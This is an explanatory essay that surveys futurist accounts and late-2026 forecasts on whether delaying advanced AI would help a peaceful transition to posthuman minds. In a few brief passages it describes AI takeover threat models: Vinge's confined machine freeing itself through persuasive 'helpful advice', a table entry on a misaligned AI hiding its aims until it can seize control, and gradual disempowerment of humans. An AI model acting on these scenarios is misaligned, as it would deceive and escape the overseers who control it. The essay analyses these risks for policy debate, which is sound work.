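# Would Delaying Advanced AI Help Bring About a Peaceful Transition to Posthuman Minds?

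## What would be delayed, and what would count as a peaceful transition

A posthuman mind is a mind, of human or machine origin, whose general capacities far exceed those of any present human. No such mind exists yet, but many futurists expect one, and some think people should slow the technologies that lead to it. In this debate, a delay is any measure that makes a technology arrive later than it otherwise would. Delays include slowdowns, pauses (temporary stops to a defined activity) and relinquishment (giving up a line of technology with no plan to resume it).

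People can agree on the dates and treaty terms of a delay and still disagree about what the extra time would be worth. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, has the US and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) from 2030 to 2040. A supporter would expect people to use those ten years to solve technical problems and write laws. A critic would expect people in 2040 to face the same decision and be no better placed to make it, after a decade of deaths that better medicine might have prevented.

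### Three routes, and why slowing one may not be enough

Machine intelligence, in which engineers build AI systems that eventually surpass people, gets nearly all the attention in 2026. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes a future in which cheap machines could do almost all human work, including scientific research. Research matters most because machines that can do it can design their own successors. Each generation might then arrive faster than the last, a process called an intelligence explosion.

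In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain and run a computer model of it detailed enough to think as that brain would. A faithful copy would start out no wiser than the original, but it could run faster, and its owners could make many more copies. Enhancement instead uses drugs, genetic changes or brain-computer interfaces to raise the abilities of living people.

These routes interact. Bostrom's main example is that work on brain emulation may produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's mechanisms without copying any person (*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*). A government that halted AI laboratories but kept funding brain scanning could end up with AI anyway, by a path that Bostrom thinks is probably worse. If emulation came first and AI later, the world would go through two transitions. The second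 should be less explosive, since many fast emulations would already be there to manage it, but Bostrom is still unsure whether this would reduce the total risk.

The two machine-based routes, AI and emulation, both depend on computer chips, so a limit on chips would slow both but barely affect genetic enhancement. Delaying machine superintelligence would therefore not necessarily delay posthuman minds. If AI training were limited while chip factories kept running, unused computing power would build up (an "overhang") and could allow a sudden jump when the limit ended. Some supporters of enhancement hope that cleverer humans could keep up with machines, so a ban on it might leave humans less able to do so. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, allows that brain-computer interfaces and intelligence augmentation may help against a rogue AI, but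 warns that they may also create new possibilities for misuse.

### What a delay slows, how long it lasts and what ends it

A delay can apply to research (finding new methods), training (the large computations that produce a model), deployment (releasing the model to users) or human enhancement. Which of these a rule covers matters a good deal.

Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the models behind the speed-up were internal ones that Anthropic had not released. In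 informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable of them estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. These self-reports are weak evidence of the size of the effect, but decent evidence that it happens inside the company before release, so a pause on deployment alone would not have stopped it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to produce a model) did not cause the acceleration, so a cap that held this growth to its old rate would probably not have prevented it either. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments is a likely driver. If he is right, a cap would have to count experiments as well as final training runs.

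The company pauses of 2026 are among the shortest delays, *AI 2040* proposes a decade, and relinquishment has no time limit. We can judge a proposed length only if we know what the time is for. A few months might be enough to fix a security flaw, but building a new international institution probably takes years, and changing what most people value may take a generation.

How a delay would end gets less attention than it deserves. It could end on a set date, when somebody passes a test, or when people vote to end it. A date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not anyone is ready. A test ties the end of the delay to readiness, but people would argue over who writes and marks it, and nobody may ever pass. A vote gives the decision some legitimacy, though an impatient or badly informed public could end the delay early.

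Real proposals often mix these. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and security are in a much better place. This is a vague test. OpenAI wrote in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that whether and how to proceed with rapid self-improvement of AI must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". This combines a test with something like a vote, and OpenAI would need to say which prevails if they conflict.

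### Three standards of peace

At a minimum, a peaceful transition is a passage to a world with posthuman minds without war, mass death or forced dispossession. Whether human consent and control must also survive is a matter of dispute, and it helps to keep three standards apart:

- Survival: there is no war and no mass death.
- Standing: humans also keep their property, their physical safety and a say in what happens.
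- Consent: humans agree to the outcome, knowing roughly what it is.

People switch between these standards without noticing. After METR's report, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained, in an exchange that Zvi reproduces, that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Extinction fails every standard, but gradual disempowerment, in which machines take over one decision after another without violence, could fully meet the survival standard while humans lost their standing.

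The standards run only roughly from weak to strong, because people could also consent to giving up their say. Commentators in late 2026 are debating "handoverism", the view that humans should eventually hand the future to AI. In *AI #197*, Zvi opposes a handover but reports a growing recognition that strong forces would push towards one even if the superintelligence were well aligned, and that every known alternative looks worse in some way. If that is correct, aligning superintelligence would secure people's survival but leave their standing unsettled.

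Bostrom and his co-authors look for policy changes that people with very different values would all have reason to want once superintelligence is in prospect, rather than picking a single standard. They sort these changes under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency includes avoiding both destruction by AI and catastrophic failures of coordination. The method is useful for finding common ground, but less so when one desirable thing comes at the expense of another, which tends to happen with delays.

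One powerful actor could enforce a delay. Bostrom and colleagues discuss paths of development that would give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if a catastrophe threatened, for instance by centralising control of the dangerous technology. A delay enforced this way might well prevent a war, but everyone outside the controlling group would lose much of their say, possibly permanently.

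A halt to public releases keeps dangerous tools away from criminals while knowledge and power gather inside a few companies. In the METR study, for example, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is survival. But the redactions also mean that citizens asked to vote on ending a delay would vote without the best evidence.

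Even a delay that a large majority freely chose could fail some people badly. Bostrom and his co-authors think technology to stop ageing from limiting human lifespan might plausibly follow soon after superintelligence, so people who care a lot about their own survival may judge a path by whether it is fast enough to save them. An eighty-year-old would probably die during a twenty-year delay. Supporters of delay regard such deaths as the ordinary course of life, but some opponents count them as mass death caused by policy. If they are counted that way, a long delay does not meet even the survival standard.

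### Changing the order, if not the outcome

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. The order matters because whether a technology can ruin the world depends partly on what already exists when it arrives. Nielsen gives an example from the Cold War arsenal. It makes a difference whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after many countries have intercontinental missiles, even though the inventions are the same in both cases.

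Bostrom applies similar reasoning to computer hardware. Faster chips bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. They also help small projects compete, and he expects those projects to be less careful. He concludes that faster hardware progress is, on balance, bad from a standpoint that counts future generations. So a society could reasonably slow chip development while speeding up research on controlling AI.

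Sorting technologies in this way is hard. The mathematician John von Neumann objected in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". OpenAI, for example, argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Nielsen adds that some dangers may be "dominant", his term for recipes for catastrophe that remain extremely hard to defend against whatever other technology exists. Changing the order in which technologies are developed doesn't help with those, and the only protection is to keep anyone from developing them.

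Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. This suggests that nobody could permanently prevent the capabilities of advanced AI without ending that effort. On this view, a world that renounced one AI design would later get the same capabilities from another design or from emulated brains. The conjecture sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of a century.

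If the conjecture is true, delay changes when posthuman minds arrive and the order in which the surrounding technologies come, but not whether those minds arrive. A permanent ban on one technology would only delay it, for an unknown length of time, unless nearly all research stopped everywhere. This limits what proposals for relinquishment can achieve. But as the missile example shows, a safer order may be very valuable even when all the technologies are certain to come.

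The conjecture is better treated as a working assumption than as a finding. Nobody can refute it by pointing to something humanity has declined to build, because someone could still build it later, and "important" and "effectively cease" are both open to interpretation. Someone who rejects the conjecture can consistently hope that humanity will permanently refuse to build a particular technology while the rest of science continues.

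### How near the matter stands in late 2026

The machine route has moved quickly. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported only a small increase in OpenAI's own rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The two results may reflect a real difference between the companies, but outsiders cannot tell because so much of the Anthropic evidence is redacted.

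Forecasts have spread out as a result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Lifland's own median for the AI researcher had been about 2030, and METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. Zvi puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli does not expect superintelligence in 2027, and points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, a skill that may not carry over to everything else. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the systems handle much shorter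 tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. In surveys that Bostrom and his co-authors cited in 2018, most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2050 or 2060. Zvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

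## How futurists have described the passage to posthuman minds

Earlier futurists wrote more about what would happen to ordinary people than forecasters in 2026, who argue mostly about dates. In the earlier accounts, how much a delay could achieve depends largely on whether the change is gradual or abrupt, whether humans join the new minds or give way to them, and whether anyone guides the change.

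### A species that divides

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal gave one of the earliest detailed accounts in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He thought something like his scheme had about an even chance of happening. A person would spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and connect its nerves to instruments and machines. Bernal expected the first patient to be someone who had to choose between losing his body and losing his life. The altered person might live for 300 to 1,000 years. Later, similar connections would join brains together, and this compound mind could replace its members as they died, so it would have no natural end.

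Bernal imagined that most people would take no part in this. Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would change themselves and slowly separate from the rest. He thought this would cause less trouble than trying to change everyone, because a prosperous majority might be content to leave the enthusiasts alone. By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, they would be unable to stop it. If both groups had to share the planet, the altered humans might reduce the numbers of the unaltered in self-defence. If the altered humans left for space, the unaltered would keep the Earth, possibly as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants did not know they were being watched. This would meet the survival standard of peace but not the consent standard.

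In this story public objections come too late, so a delay would have to begin while scientists and the general population still needed each other. In 1929 Bernal thought they did, because science drew its money, technicians and recruits from the population, and scientists felt they belonged to it. He expected these ties to weaken. He also doubted that waiting would make anyone safer, because as people learn more, they want more and take more risks. But he predicted that surgeons would alter bodies before anybody understood the effects on the mind. A short pause before each new operation would help people understand those effects first.

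Bernal's case that altered humans would be superior is weak. *new man*, a later commentary, dismisses it as "balderdash", arguing that ordinary humans could control the same machines from outside. Bernal anticipated this objection but replied only that the human body must sooner or later become the limiting factor.

In 2026 the surgical route still looks remote, but Bernal's predictions about scientific institutions have held up better. He foresaw scientific corporations that would run their largest experiments without consulting the outside world, which would be less and less able to judge them. An AI company that keeps its best models internal and redacts the findings of its outside assessors is in a similar position. Bernal was wrong, however, to think that a capitalist state was unlikely to let a scientific corporation become so rich and powerful.

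### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years. Human culture already stores much of its knowledge outside our genes, in books and computers, and Moravec argued that it would no longer need human biology once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves. He called this a genetic takeover and was not much troubled by it. In a preview of a later book, he described the machines as our children and thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

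*Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The robots of 2000–2010 would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile. Those of the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment, as mammals do, and those of the 2020s would rehearse their actions in a simulated world. In the 2030s, robots would reason as well as people and start to design their own successors. Computing power per robot would rise 30,000-fold from the first generation to the fourth.

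Moravec expected humans to retire. He argued that robots, unlike the workers they replace, don't spend wages on things like haircuts. When people buy goods from a fully automated factory, the money goes to its owners and little of it returns as wages, so the factory could eventually fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. He expected voters to respond by taxing robot companies and using the proceeds to pay pensions, lowering the retirement age until people were retired from birth. Robots would have no vote, and to keep them loyal, humans would write all of corporate law into their motives, along with clauses that made law-abiding companies act together against those that broke the law.

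Moravec did not want to slow technology down. In a 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University excerpts, he proposed that people catch up with it by accelerating their own evolution. Yet his retirement plan needs time. Legislatures have to pass the taxes before the owners become too powerful to tax, and Moravec admitted that the robots' built-in laws would take time to tune because robots might interpret them creatively. His timetable gave societies decades to do both, so he could treat a delay as unnecessary.

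His dates deserve some scepticism. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought human equivalence might be about ten years off. In 1988 he predicted it for 2028, and in 1994 for the 2030s. The 2028 date looks plausible again given the latest forecast from Lifland and colleagues.

The route has been different, however. Moravec expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that learned to see and move. Instead, companies have built software that speeds up research, while general-purpose household robots are still rare. Voters therefore never had the decades he predicted of living alongside moderately clever robots and getting used to taxing them.

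The built-in laws are also harder to write than he supposed. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report that philosophers have no satisfactory formal account of human values. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences might alter their brains to make them want things that are easy to supply. Christiano's call for a pause suggests that the period of tuning is far from over.

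### A change too fast to forbid

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described a much quicker passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human minds drive progress so fast that our existing models of the future stop working. Such minds might come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from close links between people and computers, or from biology. He said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and that the human era could be over a month or two later, or even a day or two later. Humans might die out, or they might survive at the mercy of minds that regarded them roughly as we regard animals.

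Vinge thought nobody could prevent this. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He believed progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

He also rejected the idea that people could build such a machine and keep it under control. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that also set it free. Designers could build rules into the machine, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would build an unrestricted version.

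The argument from competition works well against a ban in one country, but less well against a limit that every country can check, because each government would then have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly ahead. The argument is also in tension with Vinge's claim that a superhuman machine would not be anybody's tool. If he was right, the country that built one first would gain no advantage from it, and a government that believed him would have no reason to build one. It would still have reasons to build the less advanced machines that came before, since each is useful, and it might not know which machine would be the first superhuman one. Vinge therefore gives good reason to expect strong pressure against a delay, but he does not show that delay is impossible.

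Vinge's essay called for more attention to amplifying human intelligence, and suggested mixed human and computer chess teams, better interfaces and software for group work. People sometimes remember it as a plea for amplification instead of AI, but Vinge did not ask for less AI research. He conceded that he had failed to find the clearly safer path he was hoping for. Amplified individuals could form a "sinister elite", and humans carry evolved habits of deadly competition, which a mind built from scratch might lack. He still believed that people could influence the starting conditions, and in the outline of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he asks how to make the bad versions of these events less likely. He also admitted that he would sometimes be more comfortable viewing them from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

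The window Vinge predicted for superhuman intelligence is still open in late 2026, but his essay's headline claim was that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. The line between amplifying human intelligence and building AI has since blurred. Anthropic's staff, working with their internal models, already look something like Vinge's team of a researcher and a good computer, and the successors of those models may replace the researcher. A government that wanted to slow AI and encourage amplification would struggle to tell which of the two a given project was.

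### Joining the machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees with Vinge that a singularity is coming but expects people to be part of it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing and predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects that in the 2030s, microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect people's neurons to remote computers. The machine part of each person's thinking would then grow until it was much larger than the biological part.

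In Kurzweil's account, people merge with machines through steps that each look like a medical treatment or an upgrade, so nobody hands over power. People could decline, but they would soon be far less capable than those who accepted. Kurzweil opposes broad bans because he thinks they would hold back medicine that could save lives and would drive dangerous work underground, but he accepts narrow ones, for instance on machines that could replicate in the wild. He was partly answering the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who worry far more about catastrophe than Kurzweil does, also count merging with machines among the more promising medium-term responses.

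The problem is that his two technologies are advancing at different speeds. His date for human-level AI seemed far too early to many people in 2005 and is now in the middle of serious forecasts. The link to the brain is far behind. Vinge had already explained why it would be hard. A connection of 100 bits per second would help stroke patients a great deal and should be feasible without placing electrodes very precisely. About a million bits per second might be possible through the optic nerve, but only with an enormous number of exactly placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to our existing senses would be harder still. Vinge suggested that the hardware might need to be in place while an embryo's brain was developing, which would rule it out for every adult alive today.

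Brain implants in 2026 help a small number of paralysed patients communicate and control computers, which is much closer to the modest end of Vinge's range. If AI surpasses people around 2030 and the link arrives decades later, unaided humans will face superior machines for decades. Kurzweil's peaceful merger depends on that period being short, and shortening it would require slowing AI, speeding up neuroscience, or both. Anyone who wants the future Kurzweil describes therefore has a reason to support a delay of the kind he opposes, provided it doesn't also slow brain research.

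Merging also may not preserve the people who merge. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly enlarged mind could have with the person it once was. If it had very little, the difference between joining the machines and being replaced by them would be smaller than Kurzweil suggests.

### An economy of copies

In an email exchange, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed whether a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. If so, people could not use the years gained by a delay to plan for life after the transition, because they would have no idea what to plan for.

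The economist Robin Hanson later wrote a book on the assumption that at least the first stage is predictable. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he supposes that researchers learn to emulate human brains, and he applies ordinary economics to the resulting minds, which he calls "ems". Because employers can copy a good worker at will, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running another copy. Most ems descend from perhaps a few hundred very productive humans, and a typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than we do. The economy doubles about every month, growing more than 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson guesses that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, though fast ems would experience it as millennia.

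Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living in this world. Those who own shares or land grow rich along with the economy, and Hanson expects ems to generally respect their property. People without assets, insurance or charity could starve, which would fall short of a peaceful transition even without violence.

Because ems would run so fast, nearly all the preparation has to happen before the first emulation. If a parliament debated pensions for a month, a typical em would wait about 80 subjective years for the decision. A delay could be valuable if governments used it to spread ownership or arrange insurance.

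Hanson's weakest assumption is that emulation, which he expected within about a century, would arrive before AI built by other means. He based this partly on an informal survey in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had advanced in twenty years. A typical answer was 5–10% of the way to human ability, which implies two to four centuries in total. That estimate looks badly wrong in 2026, and emulation has advanced more slowly than AI. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still a long way from a working model.

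Some of Hanson's economics should still hold despite the mistake, because companies can copy AI workers as easily as ems, which would put the same pressure on wages. His psychology probably won't hold, because it relied on ems being copies of people. That was why he could predict how they would behave and hope that they would keep to familiar laws.

### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what could go wrong without a war or a sudden disaster. He too begins with emulated people who copy themselves. Their numbers could double in days. Even if they spread into space at the speed of light, their resources would grow only polynomially (at a rate of about t²), while their numbers could grow exponentially (about eᵗ). Average income would fall towards subsistence, and those who wasted the least effort would prevail.

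In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, emulated people hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, and finally to make their personal decisions. Anyone who still does these things unaided loses ground, like a hobbyist who knits cardigans. The economy could end up full of intricate and very capable systems, with nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth. In the other scenario, the workers are conscious, but competition has eliminated love, play and art because they reduce output. Bostrom would still regard this as a disaster if the beings who kept such things survived with their property intact but held a shrinking share of the world's resources.

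He says we have no strong reason to think that competition leads there by default, or that it doesn't. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so in the past.

Bostrom does not favour a permanent halt. To prevent ruthlessly efficient agents from ever arising, a society might have to ban individual experimentation, enhancement and social change, and he finds such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. He prefers to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that are still capable of enjoyment. Because a country that did this alone would fall behind the others, he concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could manage it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a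 widely shared moral code that enforced itself. He acknowledges that it might also make oppression global and permanent.

In Bostrom's account, a delay therefore does little unless people use the time to build something that can direct what happens next, since the same competition resumes when the delay ends. He mentions that a singleton could postpone large-scale space settlement until it had the technology to keep itself stable. That delay would end when a set condition was met, and the singleton would be responsible for judging whether it had been. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) follows up Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. It counts our present inability to outsource all our thinking, and our inability to build superintelligent AI, among the limits that technology may remove, and Sotala doubts that regulation can preserve the second. On this view, a delay keeps some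 of these limits in place as protections for a little longer.

Bostrom's argument depends on a guess that consciousness and enjoyment contribute little to productivity. He considers whether play and art might survive as ways of showing off one's abilities, but replies that an auditor could verify those abilities more efficiently. Nobody knows whether he is right. Selection also takes time and needs many competitors, so a single early winner could end it, for better or worse.

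Still, his mechanism has held up better than the others because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. People and companies already hand tasks to AI systems because they get more done that way. This closely resembles the early part of his outsourcing scenario, with AI products in place of modules and living people in place of uploads.

### Where the accounts part

Moravec and Kurzweil describe a gradual transition, which leaves the most time to prepare, so they see little need for delay. Vinge and Hanson describe an abrupt one, in which only the time before the change is of much use. Evidence as of 2026 favours a faster change than Moravec described, with machines arriving well before humans can join them. This makes early preparation more valuable than Moravec or Kurzweil supposed. It is still unclear whether anyone can steer the transition. That question probably matters most,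 because a delay would do little good if nobody could act on what they learned during it.

| Account | Pace | Ordinary humans | Who steers | What a delay could do | Weakest point in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal | Slow, then irreversible | Left behind, perhaps in a "zoo" | A scientific minority | Help only if it starts before the split | Surgical route remote |
| Moravec | Decades | Retire, then fade away | Voters, for a while | Allow time for taxes and built-in laws | Reasoning software came before capable robots |
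| Vinge | Perhaps days or months | Extinct, subordinate or amplified | Nobody, beyond the starting conditions | Little, because rivals would continue | Competition may not make the last step inevitable |
| Kurzweil | Gradual until 2045 | Merge with machines | Individual choice and markets | Let brain links catch up with AI | Brain links far behind AI |
| Hanson | A year or two | Live on assets, or starve | Markets and law | Spread ownership beforehand | AI is ahead of emulation |
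| Bostrom | Could be rapid once minds can copy themselves | Lose ground to more efficient minds | Nobody, unless a singleton forms | Help only if people use it to build steering | Value of consciousness to productivity unknown |

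## The case that delay gives societies time to prepare

Most arguments for delay start from a worry about pace. If AI made technology advance much faster, people would have to make many important decisions in very few years. The argument has four steps:

1. AI that can do research would squeeze many decades of technological change into a few years.
2. New technologies force governments, companies and voters to make decisions, so those decisions would come faster too.
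3. People and institutions could not speed up to match.
4. Some of the decisions would be very hard to reverse, so people could not rely on trying something and correcting it later.

If all four steps are right, spreading the same decisions over more years should improve them. This also assumes that people would use the extra years and that the delay would not create worse problems.

### A century of change in ten years

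MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and could well start in the next ten years.

In their model, the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than human thinking. The computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another factor of about three, though this figure is only an informal estimate from Anthropic. Multiplied together, these gains improve the best models as much as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year.

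AI research effort that grows 25-fold a year adds little at first but soon makes up most of the total. If human researchers supply 100 units of effort, growing 4% a year, and AI starts with one unit, total effort rises from 101 units to 129 after one year and 733 after two.

Research effort can grow faster than progress, because many fields have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development or particle physics, but they still think a century's worth of technology would probably arrive in under ten years. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier fits the early part of this forecast. But the finding covers only AI research, and a doubling is much less than a tenfold acceleration across the rest of technology.

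To show what tenfold acceleration would feel like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

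Faster technological change would leave less time to prepare because people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

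AI advisers would help, but the people in charge would still have to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that rapid progress would create problems that human decision-making is badly suited to handle, though they don't claim it would be worse overall than ordinary progress.

### Which decisions could wait for a superintelligence

A sceptic could reply that only alignment needs attention now, because an aligned superintelligence can solve the other problems and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant.

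MacAskill and Moorhouse answer by going through a list of what they call grand challenges. These are developments whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best achievable outcome. They set the threshold low so that the list would include more than the risk of extinction.

| Challenge | Example | Why it may not wait |
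|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | A misaligned AI hides its aims until it can seize control | Arrives before reliable superintelligent help |
| Destructive technology | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones | Arrives early |
| Concentrated power | A leader with a loyal automated army | Arrives early, and the chance to prevent it closes |
| Lock-in of values | A regime that staffs itself with permanently loyal AIs | The chance to prevent it closes |
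| Digital minds | Whether AIs that may have feelings get legal rights | Early decisions may stick |
| Space | Who may claim asteroids and, later, other stars | Early decisions may stick |
| Competitive pressure | Countries that skip safety work outgrow those that do it | The chance to prevent it closes |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can hire a huge staff of artificial lobbyists | Arrives early |

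They add the task of sharing out great wealth, and developments that nobody has thought of yet.

Some of these challenges would arrive too early for superintelligence to help. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to take over a government. Any stronger AI that came later would belong to that group, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power.

Others involve decisions that people are already making. The last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements by around 2027. Negotiators who think of large-scale space settlement as science fiction could set the rules for it without meaning to. Treaties also take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and officials need time to learn a subject. A superintelligence would not necessarily make these processes much faster.

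One reason for delay is the veil of ignorance. Before anybody knows who will win a race to superintelligence, the US and China could both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, because the expected share is the same but the guarantee is much safer. The winner has no reason to share after the race.

A delay doesn't automatically preserve the chance for a power-sharing deal. If one country pulls ahead during the extra years, the likely winner will still become clear, and that country will lose interest in a bargain. So the delay would also have to keep the rivals fairly close together.

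MacAskill and Moorhouse do leave some problems for later. They expect nanotechnology and technology that can reshape what people want to come late enough that early work on them has limited value. Searching for new drugs without AI also has limited value, because AI would soon overtake the effort.

All this supports preparation more clearly than it supports delay. Governments can draft rules on space or on the rights of digital minds without slowing AI, and the paper lists slowing the explosion as one of many things to do. Delay is necessary only where preparation would take longer than the time left, which is probably true of alignment and new international institutions.

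### Slowing the fast part

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) treats slowing as a way to keep options open. He wants to delay moments that could commit civilisation to a single path, such as a rush to claim resources in space, and to attach expiry dates to major new laws and institutions.

His example of an expiry date is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Countries joined under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join. An expiry date wouldn't slow AI, but it would reduce the harm a rushed decision could do, which is much of what supporters of delay hope for.

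Slowing the intelligence explosion would postpone many of these moments at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse even suggest that starting it sooner could help. If researchers found better algorithms now, less would remain to discover when AI took over the research, so the process would reach the limits of the available hardware sooner and its fastest period would be less extreme. The explosion would start earlier but finish later. This approach is risky, because if they are wrong about those limits, it would only bring the explosion closer.

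Forethought also lists more conventional ways to slow AI development. A country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the crucial time without being overtaken. Governments could require safety tests for any AI that works on AI development, or limit how many chips and power stations companies build each year. Chips and power stations are easier to regulate than software because inspectors can see them. MacAskill warns that a single leader or project could gain far too much power, so he prefers a coalition, a fully global project, or a leading country that divides power among several companies.

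The main obstacle to delay is that the American and Chinese governments may each fear the other will secretly speed up. MacAskill replies that neither country's leadership would want an economy that doubles every six months, because such growth could remove them from office. He also expects each country's spies to notice if the other cheated, so each could repeatedly punish cheating and reward compliance.

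Whether this works depends on how much a country could gain from one betrayal. In the standard model of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, T is what a country gains by racing while its rival holds back, R is what each gets when both hold back, and P is what each gets when both race. Holding back is the better choice if a country gives next year's result a weight of at least (T − R)/(T − P) relative to this year's. When T is modest, this condition is easy to meet. If a country could win permanent control of the world by racing in secret, T is enormous and the required weight approaches 1. The loser might also be unable to retaliate. MacAskill's argument is therefore most convincing while nobody is close to a decisive lead, which is a reason to make an agreement early.

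### What Plan A would do with ten years

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which six people wrote for the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement of this kind year by year. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the six, says that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

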